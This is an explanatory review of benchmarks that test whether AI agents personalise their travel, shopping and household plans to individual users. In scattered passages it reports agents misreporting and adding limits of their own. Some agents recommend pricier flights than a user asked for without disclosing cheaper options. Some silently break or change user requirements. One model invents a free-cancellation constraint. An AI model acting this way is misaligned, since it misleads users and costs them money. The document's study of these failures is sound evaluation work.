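# Testing whether AI agents fit their plans and tool use to the individual user

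## What it means for a plan to be fitted to a user

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling outside software and responding to the results. For example, if someone asks for a weekend away, the agent might search for trains, compare hotels, reserve a table and pay. Most such requests have many workable answers, and the right one depends on who asked. To test whether agents find it, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

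A *tool call* is a request from the agent to outside software. It specifies a tool, such as a hotel search, and values for the tool's parameters, such as Chicago, two nights, and at most $150 a night. A *plan* is an ordered set of steps towards the user's goal. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) represents a plan as a sequence of pairs, each containing a tool and its parameters. Either the tool or the parameters can be wrong for the user. An agent might look up car hire for someone who does not drive, or correctly search for hotels but set a price limit twice what the user can afford. A *user profile* is a description of someone's traits and preferences, in prose or as a list of fields. Some tests give the agent this profile, while others hide it to see how much the agent can find out for itself.

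### One request, two people

Two people send an agent the same message, asking it to plan and book a weekend in Chicago. Ana walks slowly, is vegetarian and has $600 for the whole trip. Ben likes packed days and late nights and has no budget limit.

The agent proposes two nights in a decent downtown hotel. Saturday has a river cruise, the Art Institute, a long walk up the lake to Lincoln Park, dinner at a popular steakhouse and a blues club until one in the morning. Sunday has another museum and a ball game before the trip home. Every stop is open at the planned time, the travel times are realistic, and the total is $950. Ben is delighted with the plan, but Ana cannot afford it, cannot eat the dinner and would be exhausted by Saturday lunchtime.

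Suppose the agent had instead made a safer plan, with two sights a day, a vegetarian café, a cheap hotel and an early night, all for $560. This plan would suit Ana. It would also meet all of Ben's requirements, but he would find it dull. Ana's budget and diet are hard constraints, which a plan must meet to be acceptable, while Ben's wish for late nights is a soft preference, which makes one acceptable plan better than another. Neither plan is bad in itself, but each is bad for one of the two users.

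### The user as a term in the formula

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, express the difference by adding one symbol to a formula. An ordinary agent chooses its actions by

π(a|s,h)

The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. The whole expression is the probability that the agent takes action a, given s and h.

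- a is the action: a tool call, a planning step or a message to the user.
- s is the state of the environment, meaning the outside information that bears on the task at that moment. It includes the user's request and, say, the list of hotels that a search has just returned.
- h is the agent's internal state, the context it has built up so far, such as memories it has retrieved and reasoning it has half finished.

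After each action the environment moves to a new state, the agent updates h, and the rule applies again until the task ends. A personalised agent chooses by

π(a|s,h,p_u)

where u is a particular user and p_u stands for that user's preferences.

If Ana and Ben type the same words and neither has used the agent before, then s and h are identical for both, so the first formula gives each action the same probability for Ana as for Ben. Their plans may still differ because language models have some randomness, but only p_u can make the plans differ for reasons related to Ana and Ben themselves.

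The separation is less clean in software. If Ana puts her budget in the request, it arrives through s, and an ordinary agent can use it. Xu and colleagues also allow an agent to store the preferences in h. For a test, it hardly matters where the information is, as long as it is present and changes the agent's choice.

No agent has p_u itself. It has only an estimate, p̂_u in Xu and colleagues' notation, which it builds from data about the user. They score the result with a separate function, R_u, which reflects how satisfied the user is with the whole run. An agent can therefore follow its estimate exactly and still score badly. For example, an agent that has wrongly concluded that Ana loves long walks can plan a Saturday full of them and make her miserable.

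### A good plan and a fitted plan

A plan is good if it works, for example if the museum is open, the train arrives before dinner, and the sums add up. Whether it is fitted depends on both the plan and the user, so the natural test is to change the user and see whether the plan changes. If Ana and Ben differ in some way that matters to the task and the agent would still have given them the same plan, it did not fit the plan to either of them. For some tasks, such as renewing a parking permit, the right plan may be the same for everyone.

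*iPrefBench (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, makes this distinction in its scoring. Some criteria check only that the agent completed the operation, such as making a restaurant reservation, whatever the restaurant, time or party size. The benchmark scores separately whether the agent got the choices that depend on the user right. An agent that is asked to buy a game controller and buys one that does not work with the user's console gets credit only for completing the purchase.

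The same person can need different plans in different contexts. When Ben travels with his elderly mother, for example, he needs a plan closer to Ana's. Shah points out that people book travel differently for a client visit and for a family holiday, and that an assistant with a single merged profile may have every relevant fact and still fail to identify which ones apply to the current trip. Shah's benchmark, SimBench, has 47 planning tasks for nine synthetic users, who each have two to five such contexts, and a plan that suits one context can conflict with another.

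Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, ran the swap as an experiment. They held 74 computer tasks fixed and changed only who asked. Their set-up has three devices that recur throughout this kind of research:

- A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the user. Li and colleagues gave a model one of 44 invented personas, among them older adults, students and people working to a deadline. It rewrote each request in that person's words, answered the agent's questions in character and afterwards rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. The agent saw the conversation and never the profile.
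- A *sandbox* is a fixed, offline copy of data and tools, so that every agent works under the same conditions. For 36 of the tasks the agents worked on replicas of real websites. The other 38 used the live web, which is more realistic and less repeatable.
- A *model judge* is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. In this study a separate copy of the model that played the users, GPT-5.6-terra, did the judging on the live-web tasks, without sight of the conversation. A program checked the final state of the replica sites.

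Li and colleagues tested nine models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B, MiniMax M3 and Muse Glimmer 30B. On average, the agents met 68.9% of the requirements when they received the benchmark's original instruction, and 44.1% when a persona asked for the same thing. Much of that drop reflects difficulty understanding loosely worded requests. The satisfaction ratings bear more directly on fit. In 646 persona runs the agent met every requirement of the original task, and the simulated user gave the top rating in 62.7% of them, compared with 84.1% of equally complete runs on the original wording. The comparison is not quite even, because the rater of an original request has no profile and so has fewer preferences to satisfy. Still, a quarter of the fully completed persona runs earned a 3 or lower.

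A run can also fail the automatic check and still get a high rating from the user. In a hiring task on a copy of a freelancing site, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending the offer. The checker recorded a failure, but the user rated the run 5 out of 5.

A plan can change with the user for the wrong reason and fit them worse as a result. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance and doctoral programmes to 32 synthetic users, always from the same 200 options. In one run, the user asked for the most affordable fare. An agent with no information about the user recommended a $91 economy ticket. When the agent had access to the user's inbox, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat, though the $91 ticket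 was still available.

That run is extreme, and the averages vary widely by model. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap between the two groups was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the request left price open, eight of the thirteen models tested steered wealthier users to more expensive options in every domain that yielded usable data. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that this steering may be welcome. Ben might want the better seat, but if he asks for the cheapest flight, his bank balance is no reason to recommend a more expensive one. These recommendations would pass a crude swap test because they differ between users, but a fitted plan has to differ in ways that match what each user wants, including what the user asked for.

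### Stated preferences, inferred preferences and tone

A *stated preference* is one the user has put into words, in the request or in a profile. An *inferred preference* is one the agent must work out from the user's past behaviour or conversation. (Xu and colleagues call these explicit and implicit.) If Ana writes that she is vegetarian, the preference is stated. If she has never mentioned it but her last dozen restaurant bookings were all at vegetarian places, an agent may infer it.

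An agent can overlook either kind of preference. It can also infer one wrongly, since the vegetarian might be the friend Ana usually eats with. Inference is also harder to test, because somebody has to know the right answer. Ideally, an agent would spend a long time with a user and then face new tasks, but *AdaptArena (2026)*, a benchmark for web agents, rejects this as costly, hard to scale and hard to reproduce. It supplies recorded histories instead. Because the researchers choose a preference first and then collect browsing sessions that follow it, they know what the agent should infer from the record.

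Both kinds of preference can concern either the plan or the manner of the reply. Xu and colleagues separate behavioural preferences, which cover tone, reasoning style and ways of interacting, from topical ones, which cover what the user prioritises in a given context. An agent could write to Ana in the short, warm sentences she likes and still make a plan that doesn't suit her, such as booking the steakhouse.

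Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, compared ways of picking the best of several models' answers to a prompt. A selector that used both the prompt and the user's preferences reached a predicted win rate of 65% against always using the model with the best average, while a selector that used only the prompt reached 54%. Knowing the user substantially increased how much people were predicted to like a reply, but the study leaves open whether the same knowledge would get Ana a hotel she can afford.

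Preferences about tone and preferences about the plan can overlap. The older user who wanted to confirm a price first was expressing a preference about how to be dealt with, and it changed what the agent should do. A workable rule for testing plans is to count a preference as part of the plan if it would change a step or a parameter, and as a matter of tone if it would change only the wording.

### Agents with the user's own accounts

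Consumer agents now make bookings, and a booking that doesn't fit the user costs them money, whereas a badly fitted suggestion only wastes a few minutes of their time. In December, OpenAI opened its Dots agent to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported then that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that it can also arrange travel and meetings.

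Meta's rival agent, Muse, can connect to and control a user's email, calendar or health information, according to *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). An agent can infer preferences from the kind of material found in a user's email, calendar and health data, but that kind of material also misled Priyanshu and colleagues' agents.

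*Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes how Muse works out its own plan for a request and proceeds once the user authorises it. This approval step will catch some plans that don't fit the user. Ana will notice a steakhouse in her plan, but she is less likely to notice that the agent found a cheaper hotel and left it out. Priyanshu and colleagues report that models that chose a more expensive flight rarely disclosed that a cheaper one existed.

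Companies have also begun to measure everyday work. OpenAI's *LifeVal* benchmark, introduced in November 2026, covers tasks from finding childcare to managing finances. The result Forlini reports from it is that GPT-6.2 Sol does the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, too late for Li and colleagues' experiment, so the study's scores for nine models do not describe the newest agents on sale.

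### What a test can ask

"Does the agent fit its plans to the user?" is too broad a question for any single test. Researchers have broken it into narrower ones:

- Does the plan respect what Ana has said, and is it the best of the acceptable plans for her?
- Can the agent work out from Ben's past behaviour what he has not said?
- When neither words nor history settle the matter, does the agent ask, and does it hold back when it has no need to?
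- Does it pick the tools this user would want, and fill in their parameters with this user's values?
- Can it combine all of this in a full itinerary for a particular traveller, going beyond the workable trips that an early benchmark, TravelPlanner, asked for?
- When the airline cancels Ana's flight, is the repaired plan still a plan for Ana?
- Do preferences survive the passage from plan to action, and then months of use?
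- If an agent scores well on every one of these, how much does that reveal about how it would serve a real person?

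## Stated preferences: an acceptable plan and the best plan

Suppose Ana asks an agent for the cheapest combination of flight and hotel it can find for two nights in Chicago, for no more than $600 in total. The agent doesn't have to guess her preferences, but it can still fail in two ways. It can go over $600, or it can choose a $570 trip when a $430 one was available.

### Constraints and preferences

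Hard constraints fix a set. A plan that would work in practice and meets all of them is feasible, and any other plan is out. Soft preferences put the feasible plans in order. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, a benchmark for agents that shop online, write a user's best outcomes as

X*_U = argmax_{x ∈ X} U(x)

- X is the set of feasible outcomes, here every flight-and-hotel pair that works and costs at most $600.
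- U is the user's objective, a rule that gives each outcome a score. For Ana, a cheaper pair scores higher.
- argmax picks out the outcome with the highest score, or several if they tie.

A new hard constraint can only shrink X. If Ana adds that the hotel must have a lift, some pairs drop out. A new soft preference changes the order of the pairs but removes none of them. An agent that confuses the two may treat her budget as a preference and offer a good hotel at $640, or treat a preference for a lift as a requirement and report that there are no acceptable options in Chicago.

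An agent can be good at finding an acceptable plan but poor at finding the best one. To check that a plan is acceptable, the agent needs only the plan and the list of requirements, so it can add up the prices and compare the dates. Whether the plan is the best depends on all the other plans. To know that a $430 plan is the cheapest, the agent must have looked at the rest or have some reason to rule them out. It also can't choose each part separately, because the cheapest flight may leave on a Thursday and the cheapest room may be free only from Sunday.

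### How COMPASS separates the two

COMPASS, a travel benchmark that Qin and colleagues introduced in October 2025, scores the two skills separately. Its sandbox covers trips to 20 US national parks in August 2025. For each park, it has up to 20 hotels from Booking.com, with room prices and availability for every night of the month. It also has flights from ten large cities on four airlines, and permits for day hikes, backpacking and guided tours. The hotel data keep some awkward features of the real market, such as the jump in prices from Friday to Sunday.

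Each task has a set of hard constraints, most often seven or eight, and one objective. Some objectives are to minimize or maximize a single number, such as the total price or the hotel's rating. Others are a wish list of amenities, and the best plan has the most of them. About 140 tasks ask for a hotel only. Another 70 or so ask for a hotel and a flight, and a similar number add a park permit, whose dates have to fit the rest of the trip.

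Because the data are fixed, Qin and colleagues can check every combination, discard those that break a constraint and rank the rest by the objective. An agent's answer is *acceptable* if it is anywhere in this ranking. Three stricter scores measure how often the agent's answers fall in the top 5%, 10% or 20%.

Suppose an exhaustive search for Ana's request finds 200 feasible pairs, ranked from cheapest to most expensive. The agent picks the pair ranked 45th. This pair is acceptable because it costs less than $600 and meets every other requirement. But it is 22.5% of the way down the list, so it falls outside the top 5% (ranks 1 to 10), the top 10% (ranks 1 to 20) and the top 20% (ranks 1 to 40).

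Rank doesn't show how much money Ana has lost. If the first pair costs $430, she loses only $6 when the 45th costs $436, but $110 when it costs $540. *ConstraintBench* (2026), a set of optimisation problems for language models, measures how far an answer falls short of the best one. In its problems about where to open facilities, GPT-5.2 met every constraint 80% of the time but never found the best answer. The median feasible answer from all the models was 9.41% worse than the best. In shift scheduling, the median shortfall was zero. How much the user loses by accepting a merely feasible plan thus depends heavily on the kind of problem.

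### The results

Qin and colleagues tested ten models. The figures below are percentages of tasks, with the three levels weighted equally.

| Model | Acceptable | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.6 | 51.7 | 42.2 | 34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 40.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 42.6 | 37.2 | 28.6 |
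| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 37.9 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 39.2 | 32.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.7 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.8 | 23.7 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 10.1 |

The share of answers that are acceptable exceeds the share in the top 10% by about 22 points on average. The gap is widest for GPT-5, at 29 points, and narrowest for Qwen3 8B, at 11, but comparing gaps is misleading because a model that rarely finds an acceptable plan has little room for one. The share of acceptable plans that are in the top 10% is more informative. It was about two-thirds for GPT-5, between 55% and 66% for most of the other models, and 45% for Qwen3 14B. Picking at random among feasible plans would give roughly 10%, so these agents do some optimising. They differ more in how often they find an acceptable plan than in how good their acceptable plans are.

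Both skills weaken as trips get more complicated. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to 96.5% of hotel tasks, 89.9% of tasks with a flight and 74.3% of tasks with a permit. Its top-10% scores were 77.5%, 56.5% and 40.0%. Qwen3 32B's rate of acceptable answers fell from 78.0% on hotel tasks to 2.9% on tasks with a permit. Part of the drop between hotel tasks and tasks with a flight may come from the scoring. On hotel tasks, an agent could recommend up to three options and the grader counted the best one, but on longer trips the agent had to commit to a single option.

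Qin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to agents searching too little. They count how many separate searches an agent would need to be sure of the best answer. Finding the cheapest August weekend at Yosemite, for example, takes four searches, one per weekend. GPT-5's feasible answers were in the top 5% more than 80% of the time when one search was enough, but around 60% of the time when the task needed more than five. Every other model's rate also fell.

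One user wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August, for at most $2,200. GPT-5 checked midweek dates early, in the middle and late in the month, on the theory that weekends cost more, and tried more than one airport. Claude Sonnet 4 searched two dates, gave no reason for choosing them, and booked a hotel for one night fewer than the flights required. However, GPT-5 searched only for rooms with free cancellation, which the user had never asked for. It treated an invented soft preference as a hard constraint and so may have filtered out the cheapest room.

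### The simulated user, and a check on it

In COMPASS, a simulated user reveals its requirements to the agent over several turns, quickly or slowly depending on the run. Some users are trusting, and others ask the agent to verify its answer. Half of the users reliably notice when a recommendation breaks a requirement, and the other half often miss it. Combined with nine styles of talking, from apologetic to aggressive, these traits produce 108 types of user.

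Qin and colleagues instruct the simulated user to state its objective but never to comment on how well a recommendation meets it. If an agent goes over budget, the user may object, and the agent can try again within the ten-turn limit. If the agent offers the 45th cheapest trip, the user won't object. Feedback can therefore help an agent find an acceptable plan but not the best one, which may explain some of the gap between acceptable and optimal results. A real Ana might well ask whether there is anything cheaper, but she shouldn't have to, because she has already said she wants the cheapest trip.

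To check the simulated user, an independent annotation service read 45 conversations containing 198 of its replies. On a scale of 1 to 5, the annotators gave the replies an average of 3.9 for clarity and 3.7 for how naturally they followed the conversation. In 4.0% of replies the user failed to reveal a requirement when it should have, and in 0.5% it wrongly accused the agent of breaking one. Most worryingly, 6.1% of replies (about 12) contained a requirement or preference that was not in the user's script, and an agent that obeys an invented requirement may lose marks. These replies could have affected up to 12 of the 45 conversations.

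The check also shows that these users are meant to state clearly how much each preference matters. The annotators counted it as an error if the user said that parking "would be nice" when the script made it essential. Real people often talk like that, so an agent that has learned to take users at their word will sometimes misjudge which requests are hard constraints.

### Searching more and choosing better

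The models in COMPASS date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have taken harder tests of the same skill. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) tested seven models on 240 optimisation tasks whose data they could see only through tools. Each tool call used part of a budget, which was large enough to gather all the relevant data but not to read all the data available. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a feasible answer in 96.25% of runs and the best answer in 38.61%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 97.50% and 38.19%.

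These agents had usually gathered enough information to work out the best answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.86% of its runs, but it gave the best answer in 41.6% of those runs and a feasible but worse one in 56.3%. In one route-planning run, it chose a route with a shorter travel time than the best route but far higher transfer costs, which made the total 63.3% higher. The agent already had the transfer costs but failed to weigh them, so more searching would not have helped.

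Scores depended heavily on the kind of task. Four of the seven models always found the cheapest set of tickets covering a list of items, but no model scored above 1.4% on transit routing, where each leg changes the cost of the next. A flight and a hotel interact less than transit legs do. The agents also couldn't run code, and Xu, Wang and Meng acknowledge that a solver might raise the scores. Qin and colleagues found that agents that write code were a promising way to narrow the gap in travel planning.

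Agents appear to do much better on simple purchases, at least in a neutral shop. Li, Epperson and colleagues built their shopping tasks so that exactly one product meets every requirement and is also the best on every stated preference. With about 70 products per task and nothing to steer the buyer, agents from five model families bought that product in 78.6% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, on low reasoning effort, did so in 91.0%. The researchers then added eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, rankings that favour certain products and fees that appear late, while keeping the products and prices the same. The average fell to 17.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 53.8%.

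In a bigger shop, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, the same model on high effort bought the best product in 90.0% of runs when the shop was neutral. When the shop steered it, it bought the best product in none of 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the requirements. Li, Epperson and colleagues then gave the model a tool for checking, before it paid, whether it had searched thoroughly and whether any missing fact could change its choice. The tool and a written record of the user's request together raised its score to 80.0%. The same advice given as plain instructions raised it only to 13.3%.

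They also found that agents make up priorities. When a user asked for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, without saying which mattered more, GPT-5.6 Sol usually favored whichever the request mentioned first. Of the laptops it had looked at, it bought the one that did best on that requirement in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. This kind of error is generally hard to score because someone has to decide what the right trade-off is. *CAVEAT* avoids the problem by making one product best on everything, and COMPASS does so by giving each user a single objective. Neither score covers a user who would give up a limited amount of battery life for a lighter laptop.

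### When no plan meets every requirement

Now suppose Ana wants a direct flight, a hotel with a lift, a room near the lake and a total under $600, all on a holiday weekend. No such trip exists, so X is empty and the agent has nothing to rank. To go at all, Ana must give up one of her hard constraints, and the agent needs to know which one she would miss least.

Kurmaz (2026), in *AWARE-US*, tests this with 122 requests for cars from a catalogue. Some features, such as the make, stay fixed. The user has two or four further requirements, perhaps a minimum year and a maximum price, and no car meets them all. Kurmaz gives each requirement i a weight w_i, which is zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The right one to drop is

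j* = argmin_i w_i

that is, the requirement with the smallest weight. If Ana's weights were 0.5 for the budget, 0.3 for the lift, 0.15 for the direct flight and 0.05 for the lake, the agent should drop the lake. It never sees the weights. GPT-5 turned them into a short first-person description of the user, and the agent has to pick up the priorities by asking about each requirement in conversation. Kurmaz scores whether it drops the right requirement and whether it then recommends the right car.

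Kurmaz compares three ways of estimating importance:

- *Local weighting* scores each requirement from the user's answer about it, as soon as the answer arrives.
- *Global weighting* waits until the end and scores all the requirements together from the whole conversation.
- *Pairwise ranking* asks the model which of two requirements matters more, for every pair, and counts the wins.

Two other methods ignore the user's priorities. One is greedy and drops the requirement whose removal leaves the fewest cars, as long as some remain. The other imitates a formal solver, which finds the requirements that conflict and proposes a repair.

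Each query in one set has four requirements, and dropping any one of them brings up some cars. This is the cleanest test of whether the agent has understood the user, because the agent can't tell from the catalogue which requirement to drop. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of queries in which each method dropped the right requirement.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
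|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 55.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Global weighting | 40.0 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Greedy | 12.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Solver-style | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Many of these scores are below chance, partly because the agents often missed a requirement during the conversation. The search then returned cars, so the agents saw nothing to repair. With pairwise ranking, this happened to Llama-3-8B in 45% of cases.

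Kurmaz concludes that local weighting is the most reliable method. It led to the right car most often for all three models when there were only two requirements, and also when there were four but only one could be dropped to restore a result. In the set above, it did so only for Qwen3-8B. However, when only one requirement could be dropped to restore a result, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B dropped the wrong one and found no car in 34% of cases. Falling back on the greedy method prevented these empty results but did not make the choice of requirement more accurate.

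Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B for the task and compared it with the untrained model on queries held back from training. Correct relaxations with global weighting rose from 40% to 56%, and correct cars with local weighting rose from 36% to 48%. The test set had only about 25 queries, so the 12-point gain in correct cars represents three queries. All three models are small and now old, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that methods which ignore the user's priorities choose badly than it gives about how well a current agent would do.

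A stronger model does very well at a version of the task that requires no guessing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra problems such as choosing a flat or scheduling a meeting, where the problem determines which changes are allowed and which is best. The model recognised all 720 requests that nothing could satisfy. At first, all its replies failed the content check because they left out a required field that the instructions had described inconsistently. With clear instructions, it took a correct final action in 99.07% of 540 tasks that called for a repair or a question. Most of its wrong decisions, 303 of 321, were on requests that it could simply have carried out. Calculating how to relax a requirement is therefore close to solved for this model, but these problems don't test how well it would infer Ana's priorities from her conversation.

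Many agents also don't tell the user when they have relaxed a requirement. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. When the user's requirements clashed, the larger GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a feasible option. Qwen models tended to break or change a requirement without making this clear, and Google's models did so even more. Ana might then not learn that there is no lift until she arrives with her suitcase.

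The agent could instead leave the decision to her. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes a system that works out the smallest changes that would make a request possible and lets the user choose among them. The agent then doesn't have to guess her weights, but the conversation takes another turn. Someone still has to decide which options she sees, and the smallest change may be the one she minds most. In Kurmaz's tests, the solver-style method nearly always found some car, but across all the sets it dropped the right requirement at most 22% of the time.

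### Whether good enough is enough

All of this assumes that Ana is better off with the first pair on the list than with the 45th. Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing* gives a reason to doubt that. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains the idea with a person looking for a flat, who stops when one is good enough. In its account, this is more than a rough approximation of optimising. The searcher aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently after reaching it.

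Sometimes an acceptable plan is all the user wants. If Ana had asked only for "something under $600", every feasible pair would satisfy her equally, and the agent would lose points for no reason under a score based on rank. In COMPASS, though, the user says what makes one plan better than another, so an agent that stops at the first feasible plan has ignored part of the request. The 10% and 20% bands already allow some room for plans that are close to the best.

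Searching also takes less of the user's effort when an agent does it. Simon's flat-hunter spends weekends on viewings, whereas Ana mostly waits. In COMPASS, GPT-5 found the best plans and also needed the fewest extra turns once the user had stated everything. But a more thorough search can mean a longer wait. The checking tool and written record that improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the big shop made a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, take 2.6 times as long in the ordinary one. Song and colleagues point out that one traveller may want a few quick suggestions while another wants a researched report, so how long to search is also a preference.

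A short search can also do quite well if it is an unbiased sample. If Ana's agent looks at n of her 200 pairs at random, the chance that at least one is in the cheapest 10% is about 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Ten pairs give a 65% chance, and 22 give 90%. Li, Epperson and colleagues accept this defence of stopping early if the first results are an unbiased sample. Results from a shop with sponsored listings are not, so an agent that stops on page one lets the seller choose which options it considers.

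Good satisficing also requires an agent to stop for the right reason. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), whose experiments include Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, found that agents rarely stopped searching when they themselves judged the results useless. When given permission to stop, they stopped indiscriminately, and when given a stated budget, they stopped when it ran out. If Ana tells such an agent to spend only a few minutes on her trip, it may well search for that long and then book, regardless of what it has found.

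## Inferred preferences: learning from what the user has done

Ana told the agent her budget, but she would never think to mention that on every trip she visits a museum in the morning and rests in the afternoon. An agent with a record of her past trips could work this out. Agents often have to infer preferences this way, because people don't state what they expect the listener to fill in, and many have never put their habits into words.

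Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, split the task into two steps. The agent first picks the most probable preference:

Ŝ = argmax_S P(S | C, I, E)

It then picks the most probable plan, given that preference:

Â = argmax_A P(A | I, Ŝ, E)

- C is the record of the user's past behaviour.
- I is the current request, which leaves something open.
- E is the current situation, such as the objects in the room.
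- S is a possible preference, and Ŝ is the one the agent settles on.
- A is a possible plan, and Â is the one the agent chooses.

The first formula includes the request because a record usually shows several habits, and the agent has to both identify them and work out which apply to the request. Ana's past trips may show that she likes aisle seats, quiet hotels and early museum visits, but if she asks for a plan for Saturday, only the museum visits matter. The second formula does not include the record, so an agent that works this way cannot recheck the evidence while it plans, even if it has inferred the wrong preference.

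### Three demonstrations and a new room

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference-based Planning around this task. They first published it in February 2025 and revised it in 2026 with newer models. It takes place in 50 simulated scenes, including kitchens, offices and grocery stores, and has 290 preferences at three levels:

- 75 concern the details of a single action, such as filling a cup halfway or to the top.
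- 135 concern placement and handling, such as keeping eggs in the fridge or in the pantry.
- 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning the surfaces before putting anything on them.

The main experiments use only the placement and ordering preferences, which an agent can't satisfy by copying what it has seen.

Each of the 5,000 test cases has three demonstrations of the user at work, with no label for the preference they illustrate, followed by a vague instruction in a new scene. In one case, the user puts an orange and an apple on the bed and a DVD on the table. In another room, the user puts a banana and an orange on the bed and a sandwich on the countertop. In a third, a strawberry goes on the bed, a pen on the table and a textbook on the bookshelf. The preference is for putting fruit on the bed. The agent is then given a grape, a pencil and a banana. In an earlier round of tests,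 GPT-4.1 put only the grape and the banana on the bed, while Llama 3 8B also put the pencil there.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and two small open models, LLaVA-NeXT and EILEV, received the demonstrations as video filmed from the user's point of view. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3 8B received an exact written log of the scenes and actions instead, which ruled out errors from misreading video.

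Xu and colleagues ran each of these models under three conditions:

- *Direct planning.* The agent gets the demonstrations and the instruction and writes a plan. The prompt does not mention preferences.
- *Stating the preference first.* The agent names the preference it has inferred and then plans from that statement. This two-stage method is the researchers' own proposal.
- *Planning from the true preference.* The researchers supply the correct preference, so the agent only has to plan.

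### Counting the mistakes in a plan

The benchmark scores a plan by its *edit distance* (also called Levenshtein distance) from the correct one. This is the smallest number of steps you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one plan into the other. For example, if the user always washes an apple before cutting it, the correct plan is to pick up the apple, wash it and cut it. A plan that leaves out the washing but is otherwise the same has an edit distance of 1.

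- An agent that picks up the apple and cuts it has a distance of 1, because one step is missing.
- An agent that picks it up, peels it and cuts it also has a distance of 1, because one step needs replacing.
- An agent that picks it up, cuts it and then washes it has a distance of 2, because the washing has to come out of one place and go into another.

A lower edit distance is better, so the agent that never washes the apple scores better than the one that washes it too late. Many users would find this ranking odd. Edit distance also counts every step equally, whether or not the user cares about it. It does improve on a simple pass or fail, because it distinguishes a plan with one mistake from a plan that is wrong throughout.

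The correct plans average 15.80 steps for placement tasks and 35.87 for ordering tasks. The table shows the average edit distance in each condition.

| Model | Placement: direct | Placement: stated first | Placement: true preference | Ordering: direct | Ordering: stated first | Ordering: true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
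| LLaVA-NeXT (video) | 15.94 | 12.46 | 3.28 | 34.76 | 30.02 | 18.92 |
| EILEV (video) | 12.88 | 12.89 | 11.18 | 33.10 | 33.03 | 26.57 |
| GPT-5.5 (text) | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (text) | 6.72 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 21.47 | 13.84 | 9.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (text) | 6.42 | 2.31 | 0.16 | 22.84 | 12.10 | 10.19 |
| Llama 3 8B (text) | 14.74 | 9.67 | 8.22 | 31.79 | 25.46 | 19.02 |

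When Gemini 3.1 Pro planned placement tasks directly, its plans needed almost nine corrections for every sixteen steps. Having the model state the user's preference before planning halved that number, and giving it the true preference eliminated nearly all the corrections. On ordering tasks, stating the preference first also halved the error, but giving the model the true preference reduced it only a little further.

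One preference in the benchmark is washing fruit before cutting it. Gemini often skipped the washing when it planned directly, but was much more likely to include it once it had written down the user's preference.

### How much the demonstrations add

Xu and colleagues also measured how often a model identifies the right preference before it does any planning. GPT-5.5 did so in 85.25% of cases with the three demonstrations and 50.36% without them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 57.69% with them and 23.10% without.

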